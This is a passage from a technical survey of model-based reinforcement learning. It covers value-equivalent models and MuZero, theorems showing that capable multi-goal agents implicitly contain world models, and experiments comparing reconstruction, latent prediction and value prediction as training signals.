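The idea of fitting a model to its use predates MuZero. Grimm and colleagues trace it to *value-aware model learning*, which Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski proposed in 2013. Their method reduces the largest error in the model's update over a family of possible value functions. A later version by Farahmand uses only the agent's current value estimate, which is less demanding but makes the target change as the agent learns.

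The size of the family also matters. In *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) describe a link between the worst-case error over all smooth value functions and the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. In the grid, the square above the start and the square on its right are two steps apart, so a loss based on this distance would penalise the second model, while a loss that used only the optimal value function would not.

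Value-aware losses can favour a model that is too certain when the model's predictions are random. Suppose a door leads to a room worth 10 with probability 0.8 and to a room worth 0 otherwise, so going through it is worth 8. A simple training method would draw one room from the data and one from the model, and square the difference between their values. A model with the correct probabilities has an average loss of 100 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 32. A model that always predicts the better room has an average loss of only 20, although it values the door at 10. Its loss is lower because the squared difference includes the variance of the model's own predictions, which is zero when the model always predicts the same room.

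One correction is to average the model's values before squaring the error. The correct model then predicts 8 and has a loss of 0.8 × 2² + 0.2 × 8² = 16, which is lower than 20. Grimm and colleagues compute this average exactly in their experiments with finite numbers of states. When there are too many states for that, one can draw two independent rooms from the model and multiply their errors instead of squaring one, which gives the same result on average.

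MuZero avoids the variance problem because its dynamics function is deterministic. A single latent state can have a value of 8, even though no real room does. But if the best move differs between the two rooms, one latent state cannot represent both. Schrittwieser and colleagues left random transitions to later work.

### Proper value equivalence

Value equivalence leaves open which functions to put in $\mathcal{V}$. Too few may give bad plans, and enough of them force the agent to model everything. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, remove the choice by applying the update over and over. Whatever function one starts from, repeated updates converge to the value function of the policy. A model is *proper value equivalent* for a set of policies if it gives each of them its true value function:

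$$\tilde v_\pi = v_\pi \quad \text{for every } \pi \text{ in } \Pi$$

Even with all policies in the set, many models can satisfy proper value equivalence. For policies that ignore the corridor lamp, which switches between red and green and affects nothing else, a model can leave the lamp permanently red because no policy's value depends on its colour. Ordinary value equivalence with all functions requires the model to get the colour right, since some function depends on it.

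These models are still good enough for optimal planning. Suppose a policy is optimal in the model but not in the environment. Then another policy earns more in the environment from at least one state. The model gives both policies their true values, so the other policy also earns more in the model, which contradicts the assumption. The proof needs only *deterministic* policies, which always take the same action in the same state.

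Proper value equivalence for all policies is sufficient for optimal planning, but not necessary. The second grid model doesn't meet this condition, because it gives the wrong value for the policy that gets stuck, yet it still leads to an optimal plan. An agent that doesn't know in advance which policies it will need to compare can't assume that a model with such errors will do the same.

When only a few policies are considered, proper value equivalence places very little constraint on what a model predicts will happen. For example, an agent might alternate between two rooms, A and B, receiving a reward of 1 for leaving A and 0 for leaving B. With a discount factor of 0.5, the values of A and B are 4/3 and 2/3. A model in which the agent never moves gives the same values if the reward per step is 2/3 in A and 1/3 in B. Grimm and colleagues use models like this in their proofs. MuZero's loss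 would penalize this model because it also includes the error in predicted reward at every step.

The researchers also trained such models on a larger environment, a version of Four Rooms with 104 squares where moves go wrong 20% of the time. One model moved the agent diagonally through the rooms, which the environment does not allow, but its errors balanced out in the values. When the researchers limited the models' complexity, those trained on deterministic policies planned better than those trained on a mixture that included random policies, as the theory suggests.

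### What MuZero's loss guarantees

Grimm and colleagues then connected this theory to MuZero. If a model is proper value equivalent for a policy $\pi$, applying its update $K$ times to the policy's true values leaves them unchanged. For a simplified version of MuZero's loss, they prove that

$$\lVert v_\pi - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^K v_\pi \rVert^2 \le C \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{MuZero loss}]$$

for some constant $C$. The left side is at most a weighted sum of the errors in the agent's value estimates, in the values predicted after $K$ steps of the model, and in the rewards along the way. MuZero's loss contains all of these, so reducing it also reduces the left side. The simplified loss drops the policy term, and the proof assumes that no state has a value error far larger than the typical one.

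The bound covers only MuZero's current policy, but the guarantee of optimal planning requires covering every deterministic policy. To narrow the gap, the researchers stored 128 earlier versions of the agent's policy and value function and trained the model to predict those values too. They tested this on the 57 Atari games with three runs of 500 million frames each. Scores improved overall (p = 0.044), but not in every game. The *Road Runner* score rose from about 152,000 to 572,000, while the *Wizard of Wor* score fell from about 79,000 to 54,000.

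### How well MuZero's model evaluates other policies

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues directly measured the gap between MuZero's learned models and the real environments. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander (in which the agent lands a spacecraft), and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. All three environments were deterministic and fully visible, the setting for which MuZero was designed. They then fed sequences of actions to each learned model, added up the rewards it predicted, and compared the total with what the same actions earned in the real environment.

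Predictions one or a few steps ahead were almost exact for the policy that had collected the training data, but the error grew steadily up to the longest sequences used in training, which were ten steps in the first two environments and five in Breakout. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the agent's own policy.

He and colleagues next tested the models on every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. They also used models from early in training to evaluate the better policies that the same agents learned later. The errors were large in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. This is a serious limitation for planning, since search is unlikely to find a better policy if the model undervalues it. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because rewards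 hardly differ over five steps.

In the last experiment, which tested planning, He et al. removed the value network from the search and estimated values by simulating random play in the learned model. They also replaced the learned move probabilities with equal ones so that the search could explore freely. Planning with the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much less well than planning with the true model, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When they restored the learned move probabilities, planning gave a limited improvement over using those probabilities alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and none in Breakout.

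This test was harsh because the search looked up to 128 steps ahead in Lunar Lander with a model trained on ten. The full MuZero, with its value network, clearly benefited from planning throughout training. Even so, the test shows that the move probabilities also steer the search towards actions the agent often takes, which the model predicts best. He and colleagues suggest that the model may help mainly by giving the agent a richer way to compute values and policies, and less by simulating alternatives.

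Extra search seems to affect MuZero differently in Go and Atari. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero up to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training, and its search still did as well as one using the true rules. In Atari, extra search helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations.

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, found a similar difference in the latent states. They trained MuZero with an added decoder, which had little overall effect on its play, and examined the images decoded from imagined states. In 9 × 9 Go and the board game Gomoku, the stones stayed mostly correct for several steps and became blurry by step 20. In three Atari games, the images deteriorated sooner, especially beyond the five steps used in training.

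In Breakout, the ball was missing from the decoded image even before the model had predicted any steps. MuZero would play badly if its latent state left out the ball, so the decoder may have missed it, as Dreamer's decoder can also miss small objects. Decoded images are therefore weak evidence about what a value-trained latent state leaves out.

### When the goal changes

MuZero can safely leave details out of its latent state only while the reward stays the same. If the corridor's designer starts rewarding the agent after training for being at the left end while the lamp is red, a MuZero agent's latent state may not include the lamp's colour. The agent would then have to learn a new representation and new dynamics as well as new values. Dreamer's latent state would probably include the lamp already, because the decoder needs it to reconstruct the image.

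A designer who expects such changes can train the model on several rewards from the start. This adds the value functions for each reward to the set $\mathcal{V}$, which shrinks the class of acceptable models, as it did in the grid. With enough different rewards, only the true transition kernel is left, so the model of an agent that must pursue many goals can omit much less of the environment's dynamics.

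## When pursuing many goals requires a model of the world

Many agents are *model-free*, meaning they learn a policy or a value function directly from experience, without an explicit world model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks defended a similar approach in 1991, arguing that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of it. But several recent theorems show that if an agent does well enough at enough different goals, its choices or its values determine the transition kernel, even if nobody built a model into it.

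### Reading probabilities from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that sees the full state of a finite environment and can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions deterministically. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher at the next step, or a set of alternative sequences, of which the agent only has to complete one. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has a *failure rate* of $\delta$ if, for every goal up to some depth $D$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

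Suppose an outsider wants to know the probability $p$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The outsider picks some other action $b$ and gives the agent an either-or goal:

- Start with $a$. Then try $a$ in state $s$ a total of $n$ times, and land in $s'$ at most $k$ times.
- Or start with $b$. Then make the same $n$ tries, and land in $s'$ more than $k$ times.

The agent commits itself with its first action. After that, the number of successes behaves like the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a biased coin. With $p = 0.3$ and ten tries, the chances are:

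| $k$ | At most $k$ successes | More than $k$ successes | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | $b$ |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | $b$ |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | $a$ |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | $a$ |

The outsider asks about each $k$ in turn and notes where the agent switches from $b$ to $a$. The best agent switches at the median number of successes, here 3, which gives an estimate of 3/10. Any $p$ between about 0.26 and 0.35 would produce the same switch, so a more precise estimate takes more tries. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 gives a less precise estimate, because it may pick an option only half as likely to succeed as the other and so could switch at 2, 3 or 4.

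Each try adds two sub-goals, so $n$ tries make a goal of depth $2n+1$. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate $\hat p$ is at most

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(D-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For any failure rate below 1, this error bound goes to zero slowly as the depth grows. With $p = 0.3$ and a failure rate of 0.1, guaranteeing an error below 0.01 requires goals with about 4,700 sub-goals. When the failure rate is small and the depth is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as $\delta/\sqrt{D} + 1/D$.

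The theorem allows an agent to be ignorant of rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the most likely number of successes in 100 tries is zero, so an agent that thinks the transition is impossible makes the same choices as one that knows the true probability. An agent that cares only about the next state may not need to know any probabilities. If every action in a state had the same effects, any choice would be optimal for such an agent, so no one could infer those effects from its choices.

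Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the query in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. Raising the depth to 600 barely reduced these errors, to 0.155 and 0.031, presumably because the remaining error came from what the agents had learned. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply, but the estimates were still fairly good. Because these agents planned with an explicit learned model, the experiment shows that the queries can recover a model from agents designed to use one, but it does not show that a model-free agent has one.

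### How capable the agent has to be

The proof uses only $n$ goals for each transition, rather than every goal up to the maximum depth. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that even simpler goals are enough, each offering a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. If success has probability $p = 0.3$, three failures in a row have a probability of 0.34 and four have a probability of 0.24. An optimal agent therefore prefers three failures to one success, but one success to four failures. These two choices place $p$ between 0.28 and 0.32. With runs of length up to $n$, the error shrinks as $\log n / n$.

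Cifuentes also extends the original theorem to agents that choose at random, provided that their failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because the two options in the original query have chances of success that add up to 1, so an agent could toss a fair coin between them and succeed half the time without knowing anything about $p$. That success rate is always at least half of the best possible chance.

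Real agents are good at some things and bad at others. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that if a deterministic policy looks only at the current state and is not optimal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, at which it does worse. This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, which fixes a maximum depth, but it suggests that uniform competence is a lot to assume. They propose certifying one transition at a time instead. If an agent shopping online handles goals about submitting the checkout form well, it must have a good estimate of what submitting the form does, however little it knows about the rest of the site. With $n$ tries and a failure rate below one half, the error is at most

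$$\frac{1}{1-2\delta}\left(\frac{1}{2(n+1)} + \delta\,p(1-p)\right)$$

The first part shrinks quickly with more tries, but the part due to failures does not shrink. The procedure also needs the true probability as an input, so it can be used to audit an agent but not to learn about the world from one.

### From values to a transition kernel

Letcher and colleagues start from an agent's values instead of its choices. Suppose the agent has learned action values $Q_g(s,a)$ for several goals $g$, each with its own reward for arriving in each state. The Bellman equation links these values to the transition kernel:

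$$Q_g(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r_g(s') + \gamma V_g(s')\big]$$

An outsider who has the agent's values, policy and reward functions can calculate everything in the brackets. Put those numbers in a matrix $M$, with a row for each goal and a column for each state. For each state and action, the unknown probabilities then solve a linear system:

$$M\,P(s,a) = Q(s,a)$$

A robot can press a button that moves it to room X, Y or Z. For one goal, arriving in these rooms is worth 10, 5 and 0, and the robot values pressing the button at 5. The button might always lead to Y, or it might lead to X half the time and Z the other half. For a second goal, the rooms are worth 0, 10 and 0, and the robot values pressing the button at 0. This rules out Y, so the button must lead to X and Z with equal probability.

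If the outsider knew that the environment was deterministic, the first goal would have been enough, because only Y is worth exactly 5. In a deterministic finite environment, one goal determines the kernel whenever no two states have the same entry in $M$. Letcher and colleagues prove that this condition holds for almost every reward function. The exceptions include some natural rewards, such as the one in the three-by-three grid, where squares equally far from the goal have the same value. Adding a little random noise to the reward breaks the ties. The values don't have to be exact, as long as their errors are small compared with the differences between columns.

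In a stochastic environment, the system has a unique solution if no column of $M$ is a weighted sum of the others. This takes at least as many goals as states, or one fewer if the outsider also uses the fact that probabilities sum to 1. With that many goals, almost all reward functions give a unique solution. If each action can lead to at most $N$ states, $N-1$ goals are enough when the outsider knows which states those are, and $2N-1$ are enough when the outsider does not.

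Learning about more policies or time horizons cannot always replace learning about more goals. Suppose a door leads to one of three rooms that the agent can never leave, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 per step. The probabilities of reaching the rooms are 1/3 each in one version of the environment and 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 in another. The expected reward is 1 per step in both, so the door has the same value under every policy and discount factor. Letcher and colleagues prove that such pairs of environments exist for any single reward function when there are at least four states. An agent could therefore learn many general value functions about one signal without determining the transition kernel.

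To extract the kernel in practice, they propose *P-learning*. Ordinary *Q-learning* adjusts an agent's values until they satisfy the Bellman equation for a fixed environment. P-learning keeps the values fixed and adjusts a candidate kernel instead. In a small environment, each update is

$$P(s,a) \leftarrow P(s,a) - \alpha M^\top\big(M P(s,a) - Q(s,a)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. If the goals do not determine the whole kernel, the result keeps the undetermined part of the outsider's initial guess. Someone who ran P-learning with too few goals could therefore mistake their own guess for something the agent had learned.

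### A robot arm with four goals

The main experiment used Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. Letcher and colleagues trained model-free agents to move the fingertip to four positions, one in each compass direction. The learned values were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the model P-learning extracted from them had an error of only $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$.

One likely explanation is that P-learning depends on how consistent the values are with each other rather than on how accurate each one is. If every value were too high by 1 and the discount factor were 0.99, the two sides of the Bellman equation would differ by only 0.01.

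The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model, for goals the original agents had never pursued. These included a fingertip position twice as far away, a particular pair of joint angles, and a particular rotation speed for each joint. The new policies were close to optimal on all three in the real environment, even though the original rewards had never depended directly on speed. Successor features built from the position rewards could not have expressed the angle or speed goals.

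This goes well beyond what the theory guarantees, since the theorem for this kind of continuous environment requires goals that cover the whole state space. Agents with higher returns also had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between return and model error across networks of different sizes.

A second experiment used Mountain Car, in which a car has to climb out of a valley. The researchers extracted almost the same model from an agent trained on four goal positions as from one trained on four goal velocities. The two models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics, so they shared most of their errors. This fits the idea that agents with different goals learn the same things about the world, but some of the shared errors may come from the extraction method.

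Both environments are deterministic. When Four Rooms was modified so that moves could end in a random place, the agents needed 20 goals for near-perfect recovery instead of one. The method has not yet been tested in very large environments, and the theory does not cover partial observability.

### Goals about hidden states and goals about observations

Cifuentes proves that the theorem for randomly choosing agents still holds when the agent cannot see the state, as long as its goals refer to hidden states. Suppose the gripper in the corridor drops its item one time in five when a loaded agent steps right from the middle cell, and the drop doesn't change any observation. An outsider could ask the agent either to start with "left" and then drop the item at most $k$ times in ten such steps, or to start with "right" and drop it more than $k$ times. As $k$ increases, the best agent switches from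 "right" to "left" at $k = 2$, from which the outsider can infer the drop rate of 0.2.

An agent can achieve this goal even if it can't tell whether it is carrying anything, because the goal has no deadline. An agent that moves at random will eventually take ten loaded steps to the right from the middle cell, and each has a one-in-five chance of dropping the item whatever the agent does in between. Moving at random is therefore optimal after the first action. The agent doesn't need to find its way, recognise a state or know when it has achieved the goal. Its only real decision is the first action, which it can choose using the number 0.2 and some arithmetic. Cifuentes notes that the theorem might fail if the agent were penalised for taking longer.

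The theorem is less surprising in this light, because each of its goals in effect tests the agent on a single probability, and good answers to enough of these tests reveal that probability. The same is true when the agent can see the state. The result therefore depends mostly on the assumption that the agent is competent at goals of this kind, which few designers would ever set.

The theorem also leaves open how the agent could learn the drop rate. The agent would need either a model supplied by its designer or training feedback on whether it had achieved goals about the load. That feedback would itself be a signal about the hidden state.

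An agent does not need to know the hidden world if its goals refer only to observations and actions. In Cifuentes's example, every state gives the same observation, so the best policy is the same whatever the transition probabilities are. The corridor is a less extreme case. Whether the agent meets such a goal depends only on the sequence of observations and actions, and the five-state and ten-state models are observationally equivalent, with or without a faulty gripper. A policy that is optimal in one of these models is therefore optimal in all of them. The agent's choices under these goals cannot reveal the drop rate, or even that there is a load.

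The same argument applies to any two observationally equivalent models. An outsider can recover at most the differences that affect observations. Cifuentes does not establish exactly which transitions those goals would reveal.

### Recoverable by an outsider or used by the agent

In these theorems, an agent "contains" a model if an outsider could work out the transition probabilities from the agent's choices or values. Similarly, a triangle's side lengths determine its angles, but someone who has memorised the lengths may never have thought about the angles. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem does not show that the agent plans with the model, and that they are making no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

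An agent could in principle pass the test with an enormous table that lists a first action for every goal. The table would determine the probabilities without the agent ever calculating them. The Reacher agents are a more realistic case. Their values contained accurate information about how the joints' speeds change, but their policies covered only the four positions. To reach a target speed, someone had to extract the model and train a new policy inside it. This is good evidence that the model was recoverable, but no reason to think the agents planned with it.

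Recoverability is still a stronger property than some older theorems establish. The *good regulator theorem* of 1970 is well known for the claim that anything controlling a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best controller acts deterministically, and a controller that always took the same action could qualify. Other theorems show that a consistent decision-maker acts as if it had certain beliefs and preferences, but those beliefs may be unrelated to the real environment.

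The either-or query can also recover an agent's beliefs, right or wrong, if the agent's choices are nearly optimal given those beliefs. But this version assumes that the agent has a model, so it cannot show that the agent has one.

Showing that an agent uses a world model requires an intervention, like the one in which Balcells and colleagues replaced a language model's belief. If researchers could find an agent's internal representation of a single transition, they could alter it and check whether the agent's choices changed for every goal that depends on that transition. An agent that relied on a table of goals would fail this test, because changing one entry would not change the others.

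## Experiments comparing reconstruction, latent prediction and value prediction

The theorems above assume an agent that already does well at many goals. To build such an agent, a designer must choose what its model should learn to predict. Dreamer's model reconstructs observations, while MuZero's predicts rewards, values and moves. Other models predict their own future latent states and have no decoder. A few experiments compare these training signals directly, and the best choice depends on what the agent will face after training.

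### Predicting latent states without a decoder

The computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed the *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA) in 2022. An encoder turns each observation into a latent vector, and a predictor estimates the next vector from the current one and the action. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, train a model of this kind from camera images. The main part of its loss is the squared error

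$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2, \qquad z_t = \mathrm{enc}(o_t), \quad \hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t)$$

Without a decoder, the encoder can lower this error by leaving out whatever the predictor cannot foresee.

The drawback of latent prediction is that the encoder also produces the target. If the encoder maps every image to the zero vector and the predictor always outputs zero, the error is zero but the latent state contains no information. Researchers call this *collapse*. Collapse can also be partial. In the corridor with the alternating lamp, an encoder that recorded only the lamp's colour would also have zero error, but the latent state would not show which cell the agent was in.

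Some methods discourage collapse with a stop-gradient, as in Dreamer's loss, so that training moves the prediction towards the target but not the reverse. Some also compute the target with a slowly updated copy of the encoder. A constant latent still has zero error, so these methods depend on training not reaching that solution. Maes and colleagues point out that such methods do not in general minimise any well-defined objective, which makes them hard to analyse. In Dreamer-CDP, Hauri and Zenke give the predictor a higher learning rate than the encoder, because theoretical work suggests that the predictor must stay close to optimal as the encoder changes.

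LeWorldModel penalises collapse directly with an extra loss term, SIGReg, which projects a batch of latent vectors onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the distribution of values along each direction is from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The penalty is large if all the latents are the same, because the values then pile up at one point. It is also large if the latents record only the lamp's colour, which makes the values pile up at two points.

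Other models guard against collapse in different ways. PLDM, an earlier JEPA, uses a loss with seven terms, several of which keep the latents varied. DINO-WM uses an encoder pretrained on about 124 million images and freezes it, which prevents collapse but also stops the encoder from learning to keep anything new. *Contrastive* methods push the latents of different observations apart, which often requires large batches. TD-MPC2, an agent for continuous control, combines a stop-gradient with predictions of reward and value, which would be inaccurate if the latent were constant.

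LeWorldModel learns without rewards. A user gives it an image of the goal, and a planner searches for the actions whose predicted final latent is closest to the latent of that image.

### Performance on a single task

In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the preprint of the DreamerV3 article, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) compared training signals on 14 tasks by stopping some of them from affecting the agent's latent state. One version blocked the reconstruction error, and another blocked the errors in reward and value. DreamerV3's performance depended mostly on reconstruction, and the reward and value signals brought further gains on only some of the tasks.

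This comparison keeps the architecture fixed, but the version without reconstruction has little to learn from. In Dreamer-CDP, Hauri and Zenke replaced the reconstruction loss with one that trains the model's memory to predict the encoder's embedding of the next image. They tested it on Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft, with a million steps of experience.

| Version | Crafter score |
|---|---|
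| DreamerV3, with reconstruction | 14.5 ± 1.6% |
| Dreamer-CDP | 16.2 ± 2.1% |
| Dreamer-CDP, reward errors no longer shape the latent state | 12.7 ± 1.6% |
| Dreamer-CDP without the dynamics and representation losses | 6.3 ± 1.9% |
| Neither reconstruction nor embedding prediction | 3.2 ± 1.2% |
| MuDreamer, which predicts actions and values | 7.3 ± 2.6% |

The difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10), and Hauri and Zenke took the DreamerV3 score from published results rather than retraining the agent. The Crafter score gives extra weight to rare achievements, and the published DreamerV3 agents earned more total reward than Dreamer-CDP (11.7 against 9.8). Dreamer-CDP therefore matches DreamerV3 on the benchmark's main measure, but not clearly in general. Other parts of an agent can matter more than the choice between these two signals. For example, an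 earlier change to which past experiences Dreamer replays had raised its score to 19.4%.

Maes and colleagues made the opposite change, adding a reconstruction loss to LeWorldModel, which did not need one. In Push-T, a task where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, the model succeeded 96.0% of the time without the extra loss and 86.0% of the time with it, although the second figure was less stable (± 7.5 points). They suggest that reconstruction made the latent state store visual details irrelevant to control.

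These results are compatible because DreamerV3 without reconstruction lost its richest source of information, while Dreamer-CDP and LeWorldModel had another training signal that used every frame. For a single task, having such a signal seems to matter more than whether the model predicts pixels or latents. Reward and value are much weaker signals on their own when rewards are rare, as in Crafter.

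### Comparisons between different architectures

MuZero seems to contradict this, because it plays Atari games very well without any such signal. Hafner and colleagues compare MuZero with DreamerV3 after 200 million frames. DreamerV3's median score across 57 games was 830% of a human player's, and MuZero's was 693%. DreamerV3 scored more than twice as much as MuZero in *Battle Zone* but less than half as much in *Breakout*. However, MuZero also searches a tree before each move, and DreamerV3 has a different memory and a different way of learning its policy, so the scores are weak evidence about the training signals.

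Models that share a training signal can differ just as much. *Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026) reports the success rates of three models that all predict latents.

| Model | Protection against collapse | Two-Room | Reacher | Push-T | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLDM | Several terms that keep latents varied | 97% | 78% | 78% | 65% |
| DINO-WM | Frozen, pretrained encoder | 100% | 79% | 74% | 86% |
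| LeWorldModel | SIGReg | 87% | 86% | 96% | 74% |

In Two-Room, a dot must pass through a door to reach a target in the next room. Reacher again uses the two-joint arm, and in Cube, a robot arm places a cube. On Push-T, the best and worst of these models are 22 points apart, which is twice the effect of adding a decoder to LeWorldModel. DINO-WM's lead on Cube may come from its encoder's pretraining on far more images than the other encoders had seen. Comparing one of these models with Dreamer would not separate the effect of reconstruction from all these other differences.

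### Distracting backgrounds

Reconstruction should do worst when much of the image is irrelevant. In *TaskSense*, Islam and Huber (2026) tested a version of DreamerV3 that reconstructs only part of each image. A small network uses the previous latent state to give each patch of the next image a weight between 0 and 1 before that image arrives. The model multiplies the image by these weights, encodes the result, and learns to reconstruct the weighted image instead of the original. A penalty on the weights encourages the model to ignore most of the scene.

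This makes a new kind of collapse possible, because a model could set every weight close to zero and then only have to reconstruct a blank image. Islam and Huber prevent this with *inverse dynamics*, a task in which the model has to infer the agent's action from two successive encoded images, which would be impossible if the images were blank.

TaskSense did about as well as DreamerV3 on the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated control tasks, and consistently better on a version with visual distractions. Both agents have decoders, so the result is evidence only against reconstructing the whole image. Some of the gain may also come from inverse dynamics, which DreamerV3 lacks.

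MuDreamer does not reconstruct images. Hauri and Zenke report that it performed about as well as Dreamer on ordinary Atari and control tasks and outperformed it when the control tasks had natural backgrounds. On Crafter, it reached only half of DreamerV3's score, and they think this is because actions provide too weak a signal there.

The alternatives to reconstruction discard different information. Latent prediction tends to drop what the model cannot predict, so it may still keep the corridor's lamp, which is irrelevant but perfectly predictable. Inverse dynamics tends to drop what the agent does not control. That works well for a video playing in the background, but in Pong it could also remove the ball, since the ball's flight is little help in inferring how the agent just moved its paddle. Only reward and value prediction favour exactly what matters for the task, but they provide the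 least training signal when rewards are rare. Distractions are therefore the best argument for adding reward and value prediction to a model, but they don't justify relying on those signals alone.

In a related test of LeWorldModel, Maes and colleagues changed an object's colour halfway through a recording or moved the object instantly to a random place. The model's prediction error rose significantly after the move in all three environments but not after the colour change. This result is encouraging, but it is not a general property of latent prediction, because PLDM's error rose significantly after both changes in two of the three environments. A single colour change is also a much easier distraction than a constantly moving background.

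### New levels and new goals

A model that learns only from reward and value may discard information that a later task needs. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2022), Anand, Walker and colleagues tested whether other signals could prevent this. They added self-supervised losses to MuZero, including reconstruction and predicting future latents. This helped on unseen levels of Procgen, a set of games with computer-generated levels, but the benefits were less consistent on new tasks in Meta-World, a set of robot-arm problems. An unseen level usually calls for the same kind of behaviour as the training levels, while a new task may call for behaviour the agent has never tried.

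In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) show why this matters even for a model that predicts everything. Developers often train world models on recordings of an expert pursuing one goal. Suppose all the data from the corridor come from an agent that shuttles efficiently between the two ends. When it travels from the loading end, it always steps right. For these trips, a model could ignore the action and always predict "one cell further right" without making a mistake. But a planner that used this model to predict the result of a step left would get the wrong answer.

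Nam and colleagues looked for this shortcut by replacing the recorded action with other actions and measuring how much the model's prediction changed. The predictions changed less where the expert nearly always behaved the same way, such as in Push-T when the expert is far from the block and moves towards it.

One benchmark has eight new tasks based on four familiar ones. In Avoid-T, the agent has to move around the Push-T block without touching it. Each position and action in the new tasks is familiar by itself, but many of the combinations are rare in the training data. Researchers tested five models that learn from images, three that predict latents and two that generate images. Both kinds failed on some of the new tasks.

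They then gave simpler models the true positions of the objects, which removed any problem with the encoder. Planning worked as well as before, or better, when the agent only had to move through free space. It got worse in every task that required contact with objects, where prediction errors often grew by a factor of 10 to 1,000. A better latent state would therefore not be enough, because these models had not learned how contact works outside the expert's routine.

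Nam and colleagues warn against comparing prediction errors between models that predict different things. For example, halving every number in a latent vector divides the squared error by four without making the predictions better. They therefore compare each model's error on a new task with its own error on the original one.

These experiments changed the goal, but they did not compare models that differ only in their training signal under a new reward function. The case for reconstruction or latent prediction when rewards change still rests mainly on the argument that a value-trained model can discard information a new reward may depend on. Reconstruction and latent prediction can preserve more of the scene, but the model still needs experience of the actions that a new reward requires.

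### Accurate predictions and poor plans

A latent state can contain the right information and still lead to poor planning, even when the task is not new. In Two-Room, probes recovered the dot's position almost perfectly from LeWorldModel's latents, yet the model planned worse than PLDM and DINO-WM. Maes and colleagues suggest that SIGReg is the cause, because it spreads the latents across many dimensions when the dot's position needs only two.

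Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive but Not Plannable*, point to the planner's measure of progress, which is the straight-line distance between the predicted latent and the goal's latent. Two positions on opposite sides of a wall can have similar images and latents even if the only route between them is a long detour. The planner may then send the agent up against the wall, even though the model predicts each step well.

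The RC-aux method makes two changes to LeWorldModel's training. First, it trains the model to predict several steps ahead from its own predictions, as the model must when planning. Second, it trains the model to estimate whether one latent is reachable from another within a given number of steps. If a recording shows the agent in one place and then in another seven steps later, the second place is labelled reachable from the first when the limit is seven steps or more, but not when it is lower. These labels can overstate the number of steps needed, because the recordings may not contain the shortest route.

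The largest improvement came on Wall, a navigation task with an obstacle. Further training with the original loss gave a success rate of 52.8%. Training on longer predictions raised it to 69.6%, training on reachability to 60.0%, and training on both to 74.8%. In all these tests, the planner used only the distance to the goal. When it also used the reachability estimates, success rose to 83.6%. On Push-T, where LeWorldModel already did well, RC-aux made no real difference.

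Reachability resembles a value function, since both describe how far away a goal is, given what the agent can do. RC-aux therefore supports combining latent prediction with something like value prediction, even when the data contain no rewards.

RC-aux also raised success in Two-Room from 88.8% to 98.0%. Gao and Xu reached 98% there by predicting the result of a whole sequence of actions directly from the current latent. LeWorldModel instead predicts one step at a time and feeds each prediction into the next, so its errors accumulate. Both methods that reached 98% keep SIGReg, which suggests that the shape of the latent space was not the main obstacle in Two-Room. One could easily misread a comparison of training signals here, because better multi-step prediction removed most of LeWorldModel's disadvantage.

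The largest gap between prediction accuracy and planning performance comes from a model with no learned latent state. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies *code world models*, which are programs that a language model writes to simulate an environment. A developer accepts the program if it reproduces a sample of recorded transitions.

In one test, a cart starts near position 0. It can earn a small reward on the left, from position −6 onwards, or a large one on the right, from position 12 onwards. A wall blocks the way to the large reward. The sample comes from random driving, which seldom takes the cart as far as the wall. If each run touches the wall with probability $r$, the probability that $N$ independent runs all miss it is

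$$(1-r)^N$$

With the wall at position 10, $r$ is 0.0024, so 100 runs would all miss it with a probability of about 0.79.

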